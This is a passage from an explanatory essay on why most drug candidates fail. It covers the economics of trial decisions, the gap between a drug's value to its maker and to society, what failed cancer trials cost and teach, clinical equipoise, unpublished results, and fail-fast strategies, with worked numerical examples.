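For the earlier phases, the company compares the cost of the next trial with the profit it can expect afterwards, allowing for the option to stop later. Adams adjusts costs and revenue for time at 8.6% a year, since investors could have put their money elsewhere. At that rate, a $100 million trial eight years before a drug goes on sale counts as $193 million at launch.

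Adams also compared estimated costs and returns for individual drugs, and most had higher returns than costs. This suggests that most attempts are worthwhile for the companies that make them. But CBO often has no figures for a particular drug and has to predict its costs or sales from features such as the disease area and whether patients take it as a pill. Some drugs that look unprofitable may therefore be bad bets, and others may be more profitable than CBO estimates. CBO can't use the full model to test whether companies follow the rule, because it assumes they do when it fits the model to the data.

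The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* puts the industry's research spending at $83 billion in 2019. About 44 new drugs a year reached the American market in 2015–2019. Dividing the spending by the number of drugs gives about $1.9 billion per new drug across the whole industry, failures included. For the industry's research to be profitable, the average new drug has to earn more than this over its lifetime, after the costs of making and selling it. The figure is rough, partly because each year's spending is for drugs that will arrive much later.

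The Office of Health Economics argues that CBO's rule is too simple because developers often want returns well above their costs and choose each project with their other projects in mind. It adds that nobody would invest in a drug for a return of 0.1% when the stock market earns 7%. This last objection doesn't work against the version of the model that Adams describes, because a drug that just breaks even in that version has earned its investors 8.6% a year. The other objections are stronger, because a company with more good projects than it can run should demand more than break-even, as in the example with 25 projects.

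There is also evidence that companies turn down candidates with poor odds that would have been worth testing. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou measured how closely each new candidate's chemical structure resembled those of earlier candidates. More than 15% of candidates shared over 80% of their structure with an earlier one. Among candidates for the same disease that entered development at the same time, a candidate that was more novel by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values vary) was 24% less likely to win approval. If the usual chance was 10%, the more novel candidate would have had a chance of about 7.6%.

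Although the more novel candidates failed more often, their patents were worth about 10% more, judging by their effect on the companies' stock market value. Drug companies patent a molecule before they test it in people, so investors have to allow for the chance of failure and the cost of the trials when they value the patent. The more novel candidates were therefore better investments. Supporters of the asymmetric-payoff argument would expect this result, although stock prices reflect only what a drug is worth to its maker.

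If novel candidates are better investments, companies should already be developing all the good ones they can find. To test whether a shortage of money was holding them back, Krieger and colleagues studied what happened after Medicare Part D gave older Americans better prescription drug insurance. The companies that gained the most were those whose drugs for older people still had many years of patent protection left. These companies then developed more new candidates, and the increase came from novel ones. Many of the new candidates were for children and younger adults, so the companies weren't just responding to higher demand from older people.

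Companies with little cash responded most, and those with large reserves did not respond noticeably. Krieger and colleagues conclude that companies avoid risky projects because a run of failures could force them to raise money from outside investors on poor terms. For such a company, the break-even probability is higher than C divided by V, so some candidates with a positive expected value go untested.

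### Value to the company and value to society

So far V has mostly meant a drug's value to the company that sells it, which is usually much less than its value to society. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites earlier studies estimating that drug companies capture between 2% and 20% of a drug's value to society.

This could greatly change the best failure rate. If a company captures 20% of a drug's value and earns $2,000 million, the drug is worth $10,000 million to society. If each attempt costs $80 million, the break-even probability of success is 4% for the company but only 0.8% for society. Companies would fund 130 of the projects in the example and fail 90.8% of the time, but all 1,130 would be worth funding for society, with a failure rate of 98.1%. However, the 20% is an average over many drugs, and the company's share may be far higher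 for a marginal drug that adds little to existing treatments.

Rivals can also learn from a company's drug candidates. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel candidates were more likely than minor variations to inspire successful drugs later. When another company develops the later drug, the first company gets little or nothing for having inspired it.

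Budish and colleagues looked for drugs that companies weren't trying to develop because the rewards would come too late. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before trials begin because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. Each extra year of testing therefore takes away a year of protected sales. Society also loses from the delay, but the drug will keep helping patients after the patent expires.

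Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the problem. One took 3 years and enrolled men whose cancer had already spread. The other took 18 years to find out whether its treatment extended lives, because it enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, and they usually lived much longer. If each treatment had a 20-year patent that started when its trial did, the first would have had 17 years of protection left at the end of the trial and the second only 2, though US law can restore up to five years. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

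To find out whether this was a general pattern, Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched them to survival records for 201 groups of patients, most defined by the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials. More than 17,000 trials accepted patients whose cancer had returned after treatment, while only about 500 tested ways to prevent cancer.

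This pattern may have arisen because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating early cancers, or because patients with early cancers had less need of new drugs. Blood cancers offered a way to test these explanations. The FDA accepts blood cell counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, so researchers don't have to wait to see how long patients live. Among blood cancers, groups with better survival did not have fewer trials.

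Blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials among patients with very poor survival, for whom trials are short anyway. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials in those groups too. This makes it more likely that long trials themselves were discouraging research.

Companies might be sensible to avoid long trials, since society also prefers quick results. Budish and colleagues therefore compared company-funded trials with those funded by governments and other public bodies. A ten-point rise in the survival rate went with 8.6% fewer public trials, and private trials fell by a further 4.4%, so companies were more reluctant than public funders to run long trials. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted over 20 years and had a known funder, essentially all were publicly funded. The funder was unknown for half of all the trials, which weakens the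 comparison, but this would bias the result only if the missing data were related to how long patients survived.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life if trials for all cancers could have been as quick as those for blood cancers. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss comes to $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Companies' reluctance does not account for all of this loss, because faster trials would have helped even if companies had wanted exactly what society wants.

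The study gives good reason to think that companies skip some worthwhile trials. It doesn't show that the clinical failure rate should be higher, because Budish and colleagues didn't measure how likely the skipped trials were to succeed. A drug that prevents cancer might have a good chance of success and still be a poor investment for a company if its patent would expire before the drug went on sale.

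### When companies gain more than society

In Budish and colleagues' model, a company can never invest too much, because any project that is worth its cost to the company is also worth its cost to society. They acknowledge that the model leaves out sales that a company takes from its rivals, and races in which several companies spend money on the same discovery.

Suppose a company copies the approach of a successful drug. The new version has a 40% chance of approval, the best odds in the earlier example, and would earn $2,000 million if approved. Nearly all of this would come from patients who would otherwise have taken the first drug, and the improvement in their health is worth only $100 million. The attempt costs $80 million, so the company's expected profit is $720 million. But the expected health benefit is only $40 million, so the project would be a waste for society even though it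 would lower the industry's failure rate.

Real imitations can be more useful than this, because some patients do better on the second drug than on the first, and competition can bring prices down. But developing an imitation seems to pay about as well as developing a large improvement. Kyle's *Are Important Innovations Rewarded?* compared the French health authority's ratings of how much new drugs improved treatment with the drugs' patents, prices and sales. Most of these rewards were only weakly related to the ratings.

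Kyle cautions that the French ratings may be a poor measure of a drug's value. Intellectual Property Watch's *Key Drug Innovations Often Don’t See Market Rewards, Academic Says* reports that better drugs did win a larger share of their markets. Kyle also said that a small improvement for a common disease could be worth more than a breakthrough for a rarer one.

Some approved drugs may not help patients much. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* cites a study by Davis and colleagues of 68 uses of cancer drugs that European regulators approved between 2009 and 2013. At approval, 24 of the uses had evidence of longer survival and 7 had evidence of better quality of life. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, 33 still had uncertain benefits. Some of these may turn out to be valuable, since a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of benefit. But using the same large V for all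 68 approvals would overstate what the research achieved.

Buying a drug that works can still produce less health than spending the same money on other care. Naci and colleagues studied new drugs that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) bought between 2000 and 2020 (reported in Euronews, 2024). The drugs cost £75.1 billion and gave 19.8 million patients a total of nearly 3.75 million quality-adjusted life years (one is equal to a year of life in full health). The researchers estimated that spending the money on other NHS services would have produced 5 million. A quality-adjusted life year therefore cost about £20,000 through the new drugs, compared with about £15,000 through other services.

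The researchers calculated the lost health from an overall estimate of what NHS spending achieves, without identifying particular treatments that patients missed. The result also depends on price. Much of what the NHS pays for a new drug is income for the company, and the same drug at half the price might have been good value. Some of the drugs will keep helping patients at much lower prices after their patents expire, but a study that ends in 2020 can't include those benefits. They matter for whether the original research was worthwhile, although they come too late for patients who went without other care while the drugs were expensive.

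## What failed trials cost and what they teach

The record of one group of cancer drugs suggests that failed attempts cost society more than the "nearly nothing" assumed by the Hacker News commenter who wanted companies to take more long shots. The drugs block IGF-1R, a protein on the surface of cells that passes on signals to grow. In *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) identified 16 that entered cancer trials between 2003 and 2021. About 12,400 patients took part in 183 trials, and none of the drugs won approval for any cancer.

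The trials cost more than $1.6 billion, or more than $130,000 for each patient across all 183 trials. The true cost was higher, because the estimate covers only 129 of the trials and leaves out what investors could have earned elsewhere. The work was not a complete loss, since one of the drugs later won approval for Graves disease, a thyroid disorder.

The trials also harmed some patients. Most of the drugs were tolerable when patients took them alone, but some combinations with other cancer drugs were toxic. In one breast cancer trial, a quarter of the patients who took an IGF-1R drug with hormone treatment had serious adverse events. Wilkinson, who studies early trials at the University of Cambridge, points out that a trial is sometimes a cancer patient's last available treatment. Kimmelman argues that doctors generally shouldn't present Phase I trials as a treatment option, because people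 who join are making a personal sacrifice for research.

Testing the idea also took years. Companies began the first IGF-1R trial in 2003, and the number of new trials each year kept rising until 2012. Throughout that period, the trials competed with others for doctors and patients.

### What researchers can learn from a failure

Whether the failed trials were a waste depends partly on what researchers learned from them. *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* argues that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs act on them. A theory about a disease can be wrong even after years of supporting laboratory work, and only a trial in people can show whether it is right.

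Failed trials can also show the limits of a useful drug. A drug may help patients with advanced disease and do nothing for those with a mild case, or it may be safe at one dose and poisonous at twice that dose. Doctors need to know these limits because they often treat people who differ from the patients in the trials. In different papers, London and Kimmelman cite estimates that between a third and a half of cancer drug use is off-label, meaning outside the approved indication.

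Kimmelman and London (2015), in *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, trace this kind of learning through the history of sunitinib, which is approved for three types of cancer. Two similar molecules had already failed, one of them in Phase III. Chemists used what they learned from those trials to make sunitinib, a third molecule with better properties. Researchers then gave it to patients with many kinds of tumor in a Phase I trial. Six patients responded, and they had the same three types of cancer for which sunitinib was later approved. Sunitinib also damaged some patients' thyroid tissue, so doctors tried it against thyroid cancer, and some patients responded.

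Sunitinib's development also involved a good deal of waste. Pfizer also ran Phase II trials in cancers that hadn't responded in Phase I. In those trials 1.6% of patients died, about three times the usual rate in Phase I trials of single cancer drugs. Later papers on sunitinib almost never cited the negative trials. Kimmelman and London suspect that researchers tried too many cancers and drug combinations, and that the large markets for breast and colorectal cancer drugs mattered more than the science.

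In their view, a failure is a serious problem only if researchers learned nothing from it about how to use drugs, or if nobody used what they learned. Some trials do yield nothing, because too few patients enroll or the design has a fatal flaw. Researchers can also learn very little from a well-run trial if a company starts it on a large scale before working out the right dose and patients, because a negative result then rules out only the combination tested.

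After the failure of IGF-1R trials involving thousands of patients, experts still disagreed about whether the target or the trials were at fault. *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer* reports that several experts refused to give up on the target. They blamed the trials for using the wrong drug combinations and for not using biomarkers, measurable signs that can identify the patients most likely to respond. But Jentzsch and colleagues cite a review suggesting that most of the trials did use biomarkers.

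### Why small early trials mislead

Researchers keep early trials small so that they can test many drugs, doses and diseases without exposing many people to each. But small trials also produce many false positives. Suppose that 100 drugs enter small trials and 10 of them work. The trials show promising results for 8 of those 10, and also for 15 of the 90 that don't work. If a company takes all 23 promising drugs into Phase III, about two-thirds of them will fail, even though the early trials correctly classified 83 of the 100 drugs.

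Larger early trials would reduce the number of false positives below 15, but they would also expose more patients to drugs at a stage when nine in ten don't work. Whether they would harm fewer people overall depends on how many patients they would add, compared with how many the prevented Phase III trials would have enrolled.

### Clinical equipoise

London and Kimmelman also argue that some late trials have to fail for ethical reasons. Phase III trials usually assign patients to treatments at random, so doctors who already knew which treatment was better would knowingly be giving some patients worse care. Most research ethicists therefore accept such a trial only when there is real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, a condition the ethicist Benjamin Freedman named clinical equipoise in 1987.

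Suppose experts start a Phase III trial only when they think the new treatment has about a 50% chance of being better. If their judgments are well calibrated, then over many trials the new treatment will turn out better about half the time. If new treatments turned out better 90% of the time, either the experts would be far too pessimistic or researchers would be starting trials after the answer was fairly clear.

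The argument depends on the experts being well calibrated; London and Kimmelman require their uncertainty to rest on "accurate evidence". Without this requirement, equipoise is compatible with any failure rate, because experts can be evenly divided and badly wrong. If half of them believe in a type of drug that never works, every trial of it will satisfy equipoise and fail.

There is some evidence that experts are reasonably well calibrated. *Treatment Success in Cancer* cites a study of trials by publicly funded American research groups between 1955 and 2006, in which 25% to 50% of new cancer treatments were better than the standard ones, depending on the measure. A figure below half could mean that experts were too hopeful or that many of the treatments were about equally good. *Using numerical modeling and simulation to assess the ethical burden* cites a review of childhood cancer trials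 in which the odds of survival were nearly the same with new and standard treatments (an odds ratio of 0.96, where 1 means no difference).

In Chancellor's figures, 55% of programs pass Phase III, which is also close to what the argument implies. But the argument explains very little of the overall failure rate, because most candidates fail before Phase III. Even if every Phase III trial succeeded, the overall failure rate would fall only from about 93% to 88%.

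Equipoise doesn't excuse failures in earlier-phase trials in the same way. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* that ethicists have traditionally expected equipoise in Phase III trials but not in the first trials in people. They also describe an objection to the equipoise requirement from the ethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody, who think researchers don't owe trial participants the same care that doctors owe their patients. If Miller and Brody are right, researchers could ethically start some trials when they already expect the new drug to work better, and fewer late trials would have to fail.

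Kimmelman (2026), in *New oncology trial designs and equipoise*, defends a broader version of the principle that also covers earlier trials. He wants researchers to get as much useful information as they can from each patient. They would start a trial when experts are roughly evenly split, because the result will then change the most minds, and stop once experts agree. By this standard, a trial that nearly everyone expects to fail is hard to justify, even if it is cheap.

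### The cost of failing earlier

A company could avoid many late failures by making its early trials stricter. McGill University's *Ethics experts call for a more thoughtful optimization of the drug development* (2013) summarizes a paper in which Spencer Hey and Kimmelman argued that this raises ethical problems of its own. More predictive early trials put a greater burden on the patients who take part. Developers may also abandon useful drugs that miss a demanding target, which Hey said would be a disaster in fields with very few drugs in development.

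Hey and Kimmelman worry about early trials that predict too well. If a Phase II result convinces experts that a drug works, researchers can no longer easily justify giving some Phase III patients the standard treatment. Heynemann and colleagues add that patients who suspect they are getting the worse treatment may drop out. Researchers could then lose the large trial needed to measure the drug's benefits and harms properly.

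If the early result is correct, this seems a fairly small drawback to knowing sooner that a drug works. The greater danger is a convincing but wrong early result, and small trials produce many of these.

### The casino criticism and CAR-T

Ruxandra Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) makes a more ambitious case for learning from failure. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which aims to make trials faster, more numerous and more informative. She had defended this aim in *To Get More Effective Drugs, We Need More Human Trials*, an essay with the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell (listed in Siebe, *Why clinical trials are broken & how to fix them*, 2026).

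Teslo reports that critics of the essay said making trials more efficient risked treating biotechnology like a casino. They argued that patients would take more potentially harmful drugs and that companies should focus on designing better ones. Teslo replies that the critics wrongly assume each drug has a fixed chance of success, like a bet on roulette. Unlike a lost bet, a failed trial can improve the next drug's chances.

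Her main example is CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment made from the patient's own T cells, immune cells that can kill other cells. Doctors take T cells from the blood, alter their genes so the cells make an artificial receptor, and return them to the patient. The receptor attaches to a protein on the cancer cells. In the first versions, a single signaling component, CD3ζ, then triggered the T cell to kill.

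The altered cells killed tumor cells very well in the laboratory but brought patients no lasting benefit. They might have failed to recognize the cancer, the signal might have been too weak, or something else might have gone wrong inside the body. Researchers ran small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients, and took many measurements. They measured the altered cells' DNA in patients' blood and found that the cells were plentiful at first but that their numbers soon fell. Other tests showed that the cells could recognize and kill cancer cells in patients but became less active over time.

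The receptor was therefore finding its target, and the problem probably came afterwards. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working. Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a component called 4-1BB to supply that signal. In a study published in 2011, the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. The dose was less than a hundredth of that used in one trial of the earlier design, and the researchers wrote that they hadn't expected so few cells to have a visible effect on the cancer.

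The ELIANA trial later tested the improved therapy in children and young adults with a form of leukemia that had returned or resisted treatment. Teslo reports that 82% had a complete remission and that about 55–60% were alive after five years, compared with 10–20% under earlier treatments. The FDA approved the therapy, Kymriah, in 2017. ELIANA had no randomized comparison group, but the difference in survival is too large to be explained by chance.

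A critic could say that the designers of CAR-T should have included the second signal from the start, since immunologists knew about it. But laboratory tests had not revealed any fault, and researchers learned from the early trials which of several possible faults to fix. Teslo picked CAR-T in hindsight, as a success, so the example shows that trials can improve later odds but not how often they do. The IGF-1R drugs went through 183 trials without leading to a cancer drug.

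Scannell also co-wrote the IGF-1R study, which called for better laboratory models and better decisions before trials begin. So someone can want more trials and still want companies to choose more carefully what they test.

### Unpublished results

Other researchers can learn from a failed drug only if they hear about it. London and Kimmelman cite a study that found published results for only 37% of the trials of drugs that reached Phase III but never won approval. By contrast, *Reporting Bias in Drug Trials Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* found that 77% of the trials in a set of applications to sell new drugs had been published. The two studies used different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

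The small early trials that Teslo values most may be the worst reported. Another study that London and Kimmelman cite found that researchers published only 17% of Phase I trials in healthy volunteers. In *Non-Publication Is Common among Phase 1, Single-Center, Not Prospectively Registered*, van den Bogert, Souverein and colleagues (2016) followed all the drug trials that Dutch ethics boards reviewed in 2007. They found that non-publication was common in Phase I trials, single-center trials and trials that stopped early. Many of the early CAR-T studies were Phase I trials at a single center. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials* cites estimates that fewer than half of the drug trials university researchers start lead to a publication.

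Most of these figures are about ten years old or more, and reporting may have improved since. A newer but much narrower review, *Repurposing radiosensitising medicines for radiotherapy* (2024), looked at 125 trials of drugs meant to make radiotherapy work better. In 30, the researchers stopped the trial without explanation, let the public record go out of date, or published no results within two years.

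Non-publication can change whether a risky trial is worth running. In the earlier example with $80 million trials and $2,000 million drugs, a candidate with a 3% chance of success loses $20 million on average. If researchers would learn enough from its failure to raise another candidate's chance from 5% to 7%, those two percentage points would be worth $40 million. The first candidate has a 97% chance of failing, so the lesson adds about $39 million to its average value, which more than offsets the loss and makes the trial worth running.

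If there is only a 37% chance that the other researchers ever see the results, the lesson adds only about $14 million. That doesn't make up for the loss, so the trial is no longer worth running. (A company can still learn from its own unpublished failures, so secrecy matters most when the next candidate belongs to someone else.)

Companies have reasons not to publish negative results. London and Kimmelman explain that rivals can exploit them, that investors prefer a story without setbacks, and that such results can reduce off-label sales. They suggest that public funders hold back the last part of a grant until researchers release their data, and that lawmakers extend protection from competitors for companies that publish.

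Teslo proposes buying the files that companies prepared for regulators when those companies go out of business, and making the files public. They record the companies' experiments and the regulators' advice. McKenzie (2026), in *We should stop burning pharma trials’ lab notes, with Ruxandra Teslo*, describes the aim as a "Stack Overflow of clinical development", after the website where programmers share solutions.

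### Volume over quality

Phelan argues that the present rules encourage companies to behave much as the casino critics fear. He writes that because a candidate can enter trials once regulators accept that it is safe enough to test, companies have an incentive to test as many as possible in people and hope that one succeeds. A start-up can use a successful Phase I trial to raise money or to sell the drug to a larger company before anyone knows whether it works.

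This incentive has limits, since investors and buyers know that most drugs fail in Phase II and should pay less for those that haven't yet passed it. They will overpay only if they can't tell a weak candidate from a strong one, but telling them apart is often hard after Phase I.

Phelan also complains that companies move trials to countries where testing is cheap and quick. Teslo sees an advantage in this. She notes that full commercial manufacturing standards can make an early CAR-T study cost millions, even with a handful of patients, and she praises Australia for allowing more flexible standards in small trials. Cheap trials could help researchers learn faster or help companies test weak drugs, depending on who runs them and why.

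Phelan proposes that review committees ask for human-relevant evidence that a drug might work. For diseases with failure rates above 95%, he wants regulators to consider requiring validated tests based on human cells or computer models. But he reports that no developer has yet applied to the FDA's program for new testing tools to have one qualified for predicting a drug's benefits.

Such a rule might have stopped some of the IGF-1R drugs. Jentzsch and colleagues looked at 62 published results from tests of these drugs on human tumors growing in animals, and in half of them the drugs slowed the tumor's growth by less than 50%. But the first CAR-T cells would probably have passed a test on human cells, since they killed tumor cells so well in the laboratory and their fault appeared only in patients.

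Another possible check is to see how similar drugs fared. In 2016, a healthy volunteer died and others fell seriously ill in a French trial of a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. BioEd Online's *Consider drug efficacy before first in human trials* reports that the animal studies showed only moderate benefits. According to experts quoted in the press, at least five drugs designed to act similarly had already failed to help people. Bial maintains that nobody could have predicted the harm and that it followed all the rules for human testing.

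Kimmelman and London (2011) had recommended this kind of check five years earlier in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*. They wanted anyone judging a proposed trial to consider both the evidence on the drug itself and how earlier drugs aimed at related biological pathways had fared. Reviewers can do this only if companies publish the results of their failed trials.

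## Stopping early and the effect of aiming at few failures

Companies test drugs in stages so that they can stop before spending the whole budget. Each stage works like a financial option, which is the right to buy something later at a set price without having to buy it. A company that pays for a Phase I trial gets information about the drug and the right to go on to Phase II. If the results are bad, it stops and loses only what it has already spent.

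Suppose Phase I costs $30 million, Phase II $60 million and Phase III $300 million, and an approved drug is worth $2,000 million. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the cost of waiting. Drugs pass at the rates Chancellor found for 2014–2023: 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II, 55% in Phase III and 92% at the final review. If a company had to commit to all three trials in advance, it would spend $390 million on each candidate for a 6.7% chance of success. That chance is worth $133 million, so the company would lose $257 million per candidate on average. But a company that can stop after a failed trial pays for Phase II only 47% of the time and for Phase III only 13% of the time. Its average cost falls to $98 million per candidate, so it gains $35 million on average.

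At each step, the company should compare the cost of the next trial with what the company can still gain, and ignore what it has already spent. In this example, Phase III is worth running if the drug has at least a 16% chance of passing. The company should therefore continue with a drug that has a 20% chance, although it will probably fail, and stop work on one that has a 10% chance, even if it has spent years on it.

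Some evidence suggests that companies think this way. *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (2004) reports that patents from a large sample of drug research fit the logic of options. But the study looked at why companies start new lines of research, and starting a project is easier than stopping one.

### The same failure rate at different costs

The cost of a new drug depends heavily on when the failures happen. The table uses the same three pass rates in different orders, with the same trial costs as before.

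| Pass rates in Phases I, II and III | Average cost per candidate | Cost per approved drug | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 47%, 55% | $86 million | $1,296 million | 93.3% |
| 47%, 28%, 55% (Chancellor's order) | $98 million | $1,467 million | 93.3% |
| 55%, 47%, 28% | $141 million | $2,111 million | 93.3% |

When most of the failures come in Phase I, the average cost is:

$30 million + 0.28 × $60 million + 0.28 × 0.47 × $300 million = $86 million

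Dividing this by the 6.66% chance of approval gives $1,296 million per approved drug. When most drugs fail in Phase III instead, each approval costs $815 million more, or $2,111 million. If two companies both fail 93.3% of the time and an approved drug is worth $2,000 million, the company with early failures makes a profit and the one with late failures loses money.

Failing drugs earlier costs money, because a Phase I trial that rules out more drugs has to enroll more patients or measure more things. Lowering the Phase I pass rate from 47% to 28%, and raising the Phase II rate enough that the same share of drugs passes both, saves about $11 million per candidate before counting the added cost of the stricter trial. If that trial costs $45 million instead of $30 million, the company would do better to keep the old one.

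### Which candidate to try first

A company with several candidates also has to decide which to test first. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his version, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize, and has to pay a fee to open each one. She can stop at any time, but she can keep only the best prize she has found.

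Weitzman gives each box a reservation price. If Pandora already held a prize worth that much, opening the box would be just barely worth the fee. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when her best prize is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box. If there is no delay, a box that costs c to open and contains a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation price of R − c/p.

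A hypothetical company has two candidates for the same disease and would sell only the better one. Each costs $80 million to test. The safe candidate has a 40% chance of being worth $1,000 million, and the risky one has a 10% chance of being worth $3,000 million. The safe one has the higher expected gain, $320 million compared with $220 million. But its reservation price is $800 million, while the risky one's is $2,200 million, so the company should test the risky one first.

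This is because success with the safe candidate wouldn't end the search. The company would still want to test the risky one, because a 10% chance of an extra $2,000 million is worth more than $80 million. If it starts with the safe candidate, it will pay for both tests whatever happens. If it starts with the risky one, it has a 10% chance of finding the best drug at once and saving the cost of the other test. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example in the same way.

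The right order adds only $8 million to the plan's value of about $500 million. The gain is similarly small in Weitzman's own example, which compares two ways of making a product more cheaply. One costs less to develop, takes less time and has a higher average payoff, yet starting with the other raises the value from 55.9 to 56.3. Even so, under the rule a company can be right to try a long shot before a safer candidate. Weitzman calls options with a low chance of a high payoff "prime candidates for early investigation".

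The rule favors long shots only when their prizes are bigger. If every prize is the same size, Pandora should start with the box that offers the best chance of success per dollar. A start-up that can afford only one test should choose the safe candidate in the example, because it could not go on to test the other one. The rule also assumes that Pandora keeps a single prize, whereas a drug company can sell successful drugs for many diseases at once.

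Weitzman acknowledged that he left out research in which a company pays as it goes and can stop partway, as in drug trials. He thought something like his rule would still be a useful guide.

He also discusses an old puzzle that is closer to staged testing. A mining machine may break down for good at any mine, and its owner wants to dig as much gold as possible before that happens. The best plan is to start where there is the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. In drug development, each test costs money and may end the project, so a company should start with the test that has the lowest cost per unit of failure risk. Dividing each phase's cost by its failure rate gives $57 million for Phase I, $83 million for Phase II and $667 million for Phase III, so the usual order is the cheapest.

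Companies must run the three phases in order, but they can choose when to do other tests. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* criticizes companies for starting two-year cancer-risk studies before they have evidence that the drug works. If 28% of drugs pass Phase II, nearly three-quarters of the money spent on such early studies goes to drugs that will fail that phase. However, waiting may delay a successful drug and use up part of its patent term.

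### Failing fast as a strategy

*Finding Success In Failing Early* (Mahadevia, 2015) summarizes the usual advice to biotechnology start-ups, which is to close troubled projects early, while they are still cheap. Because most projects fail, this gives a company a better chance of succeeding overall. It is especially useful when cash is short.

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues proposed a version for large companies called "quick win, fast fail". Before the expensive trials, a company does more work to get proof of concept, the first good evidence in patients that a drug does what it should. Fewer drugs then enter late trials, and a larger share of them succeed. The company spends the money it saves on finding and testing other candidates. Eli Lilly's Chorus unit took a similar approach and, according to McKinsey, concentrated on work that reduces a compound's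 risk of failure on the way to proof of concept.

*Torching the Haystack* (2013) presents a mathematical model of this strategy, called Quick-Kill, and illustrates it with cost and risk data from drug companies. In the model, quickly dropping failing and marginal products lowers the expected cost of research, shortens the expected time to market and raises productivity. These gains depend on recognizing weak drugs early, and the model doesn't show how well companies can do that.

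Recent figures suggest that large companies' drugs are failing earlier. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), an interview about 25 leading companies, Chancellor says that 38% of disclosed failures now come in Phase I, up from 32% in 2020, and fewer than 1% come at the approval stage. He argues that trials aren't failing more often overall and that companies are dropping weak drugs before they become expensive.

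The Phase I share could also rise if companies started more drugs or announced more of their early failures. An increase in new drugs seems unlikely, because these companies added 32% fewer drugs to their pipelines over five years. An increase in announcements is harder to rule out. At the industry-wide pass rates Chancellor published in 2024, Phase I would produce about 57% of all failures. Some of the gap between 57% and 38% probably comes from early failures that nobody announced, so a change in disclosure could alter the Phase I share considerably. The same rates imply that about 0.6% of failures come at the approval stage, so a share below 1% isn't strong evidence that companies have become more disciplined.

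Chancellor also reports that companies with more failures in Phase I tend to do better in Phase III. Stricter early testing would produce this pattern, but so might differences in the diseases companies work on. His clearest example, Novo Nordisk, had only 29 drugs in the count by Schuhmacher and colleagues.

### Dropping drugs that would have worked

A company that stops too readily will abandon some drugs that work, called false negatives. In the earlier example with 100 drugs, small trials showed promising results for 8 of the 10 drugs that worked and 15 of the 90 that didn't. Now suppose the company demands stronger early results, and only 6 working drugs and 5 others advance to Phase III. Each Phase III trial costs $300 million, and each drug that works is worth $2,000 million. For simplicity, we assume that Phase III results are always correct and that regulators approve every drug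 that passes.

| | Original standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase III | 23 | 11 |
| Approved drugs | 8 | 6 |
| Cost of Phase III trials | $6,900 million | $3,300 million |
| Value of approved drugs | $16,000 million | $12,000 million |
| Value minus Phase III costs | $9,100 million | $8,700 million |
| Phase III failure rate | 65% | 45% |
| Overall failure rate | 92% | 94% |

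The stricter standard saves $3,600 million but loses two drugs worth $4,000 million. It would be the better choice if each drug were worth less than $1,800 million to the company. Patients could still be worse off, since a drug is usually worth much more to society than to its maker. (Stricter early trials can also place a heavier burden on the patients in them.)

In *Frameworks for Decision-Making & Lessons Learned from "Failing Fast"*, Raleigh (2025), a biotechnology investor at Atlas Venture, names Alnylam, Trillium, Pharmacyclics and Longboard as companies where giving up early would have deprived patients of important advances. She also mentions Novo Nordisk, which kept working on drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1 after the original molecules stalled. It found ways to make the drugs last longer in the body, and the class now includes the obesity treatment Wegovy.

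Raleigh considers most such cases exceptions. It is hard to know how rare they are, because a company that drops a good drug usually never learns that it was good, and companies that persisted with a bad drug get less attention than those that persisted and succeeded.

### Can a company fail fast and have few failures?

Infinite Regress was mostly right that a company can't fail fast and also aim for a low failure rate, as long as its candidates and tests stay the same. Failing earlier then saves money but doesn't lower the failure rate, which was 93.3% in all three orders.

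With the same tests, a company can lower its overall failure rate only by keeping doubtful candidates out of trials or relaxing its early standards. Relaxing them is the opposite of failing fast, because it sends more weak drugs into Phase III. In the example with 100 drugs, returning from the stricter standard to the original one lowers the overall failure rate from 94% to 92%, but sends 12 more drugs into Phase III, 10 of which fail. Failing fast can also raise the best failure rate by making it affordable to test drugs that will probably fail, as cheaper trials did in the earlier example with 1,130 projects.

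The two aims no longer conflict if the company gets better at choosing candidates before trials. Suppose 67 of 1,000 candidates would win approval, and a new laboratory test rejects 400 that would fail and none that would succeed. The other 600 enter trials and 67 win approval, so the failure rate falls from 93.3% to 88.8%. The company can still drop the remaining failures as quickly as before. Real tests also reject some good drugs, but they can still improve both speed and the failure rate.

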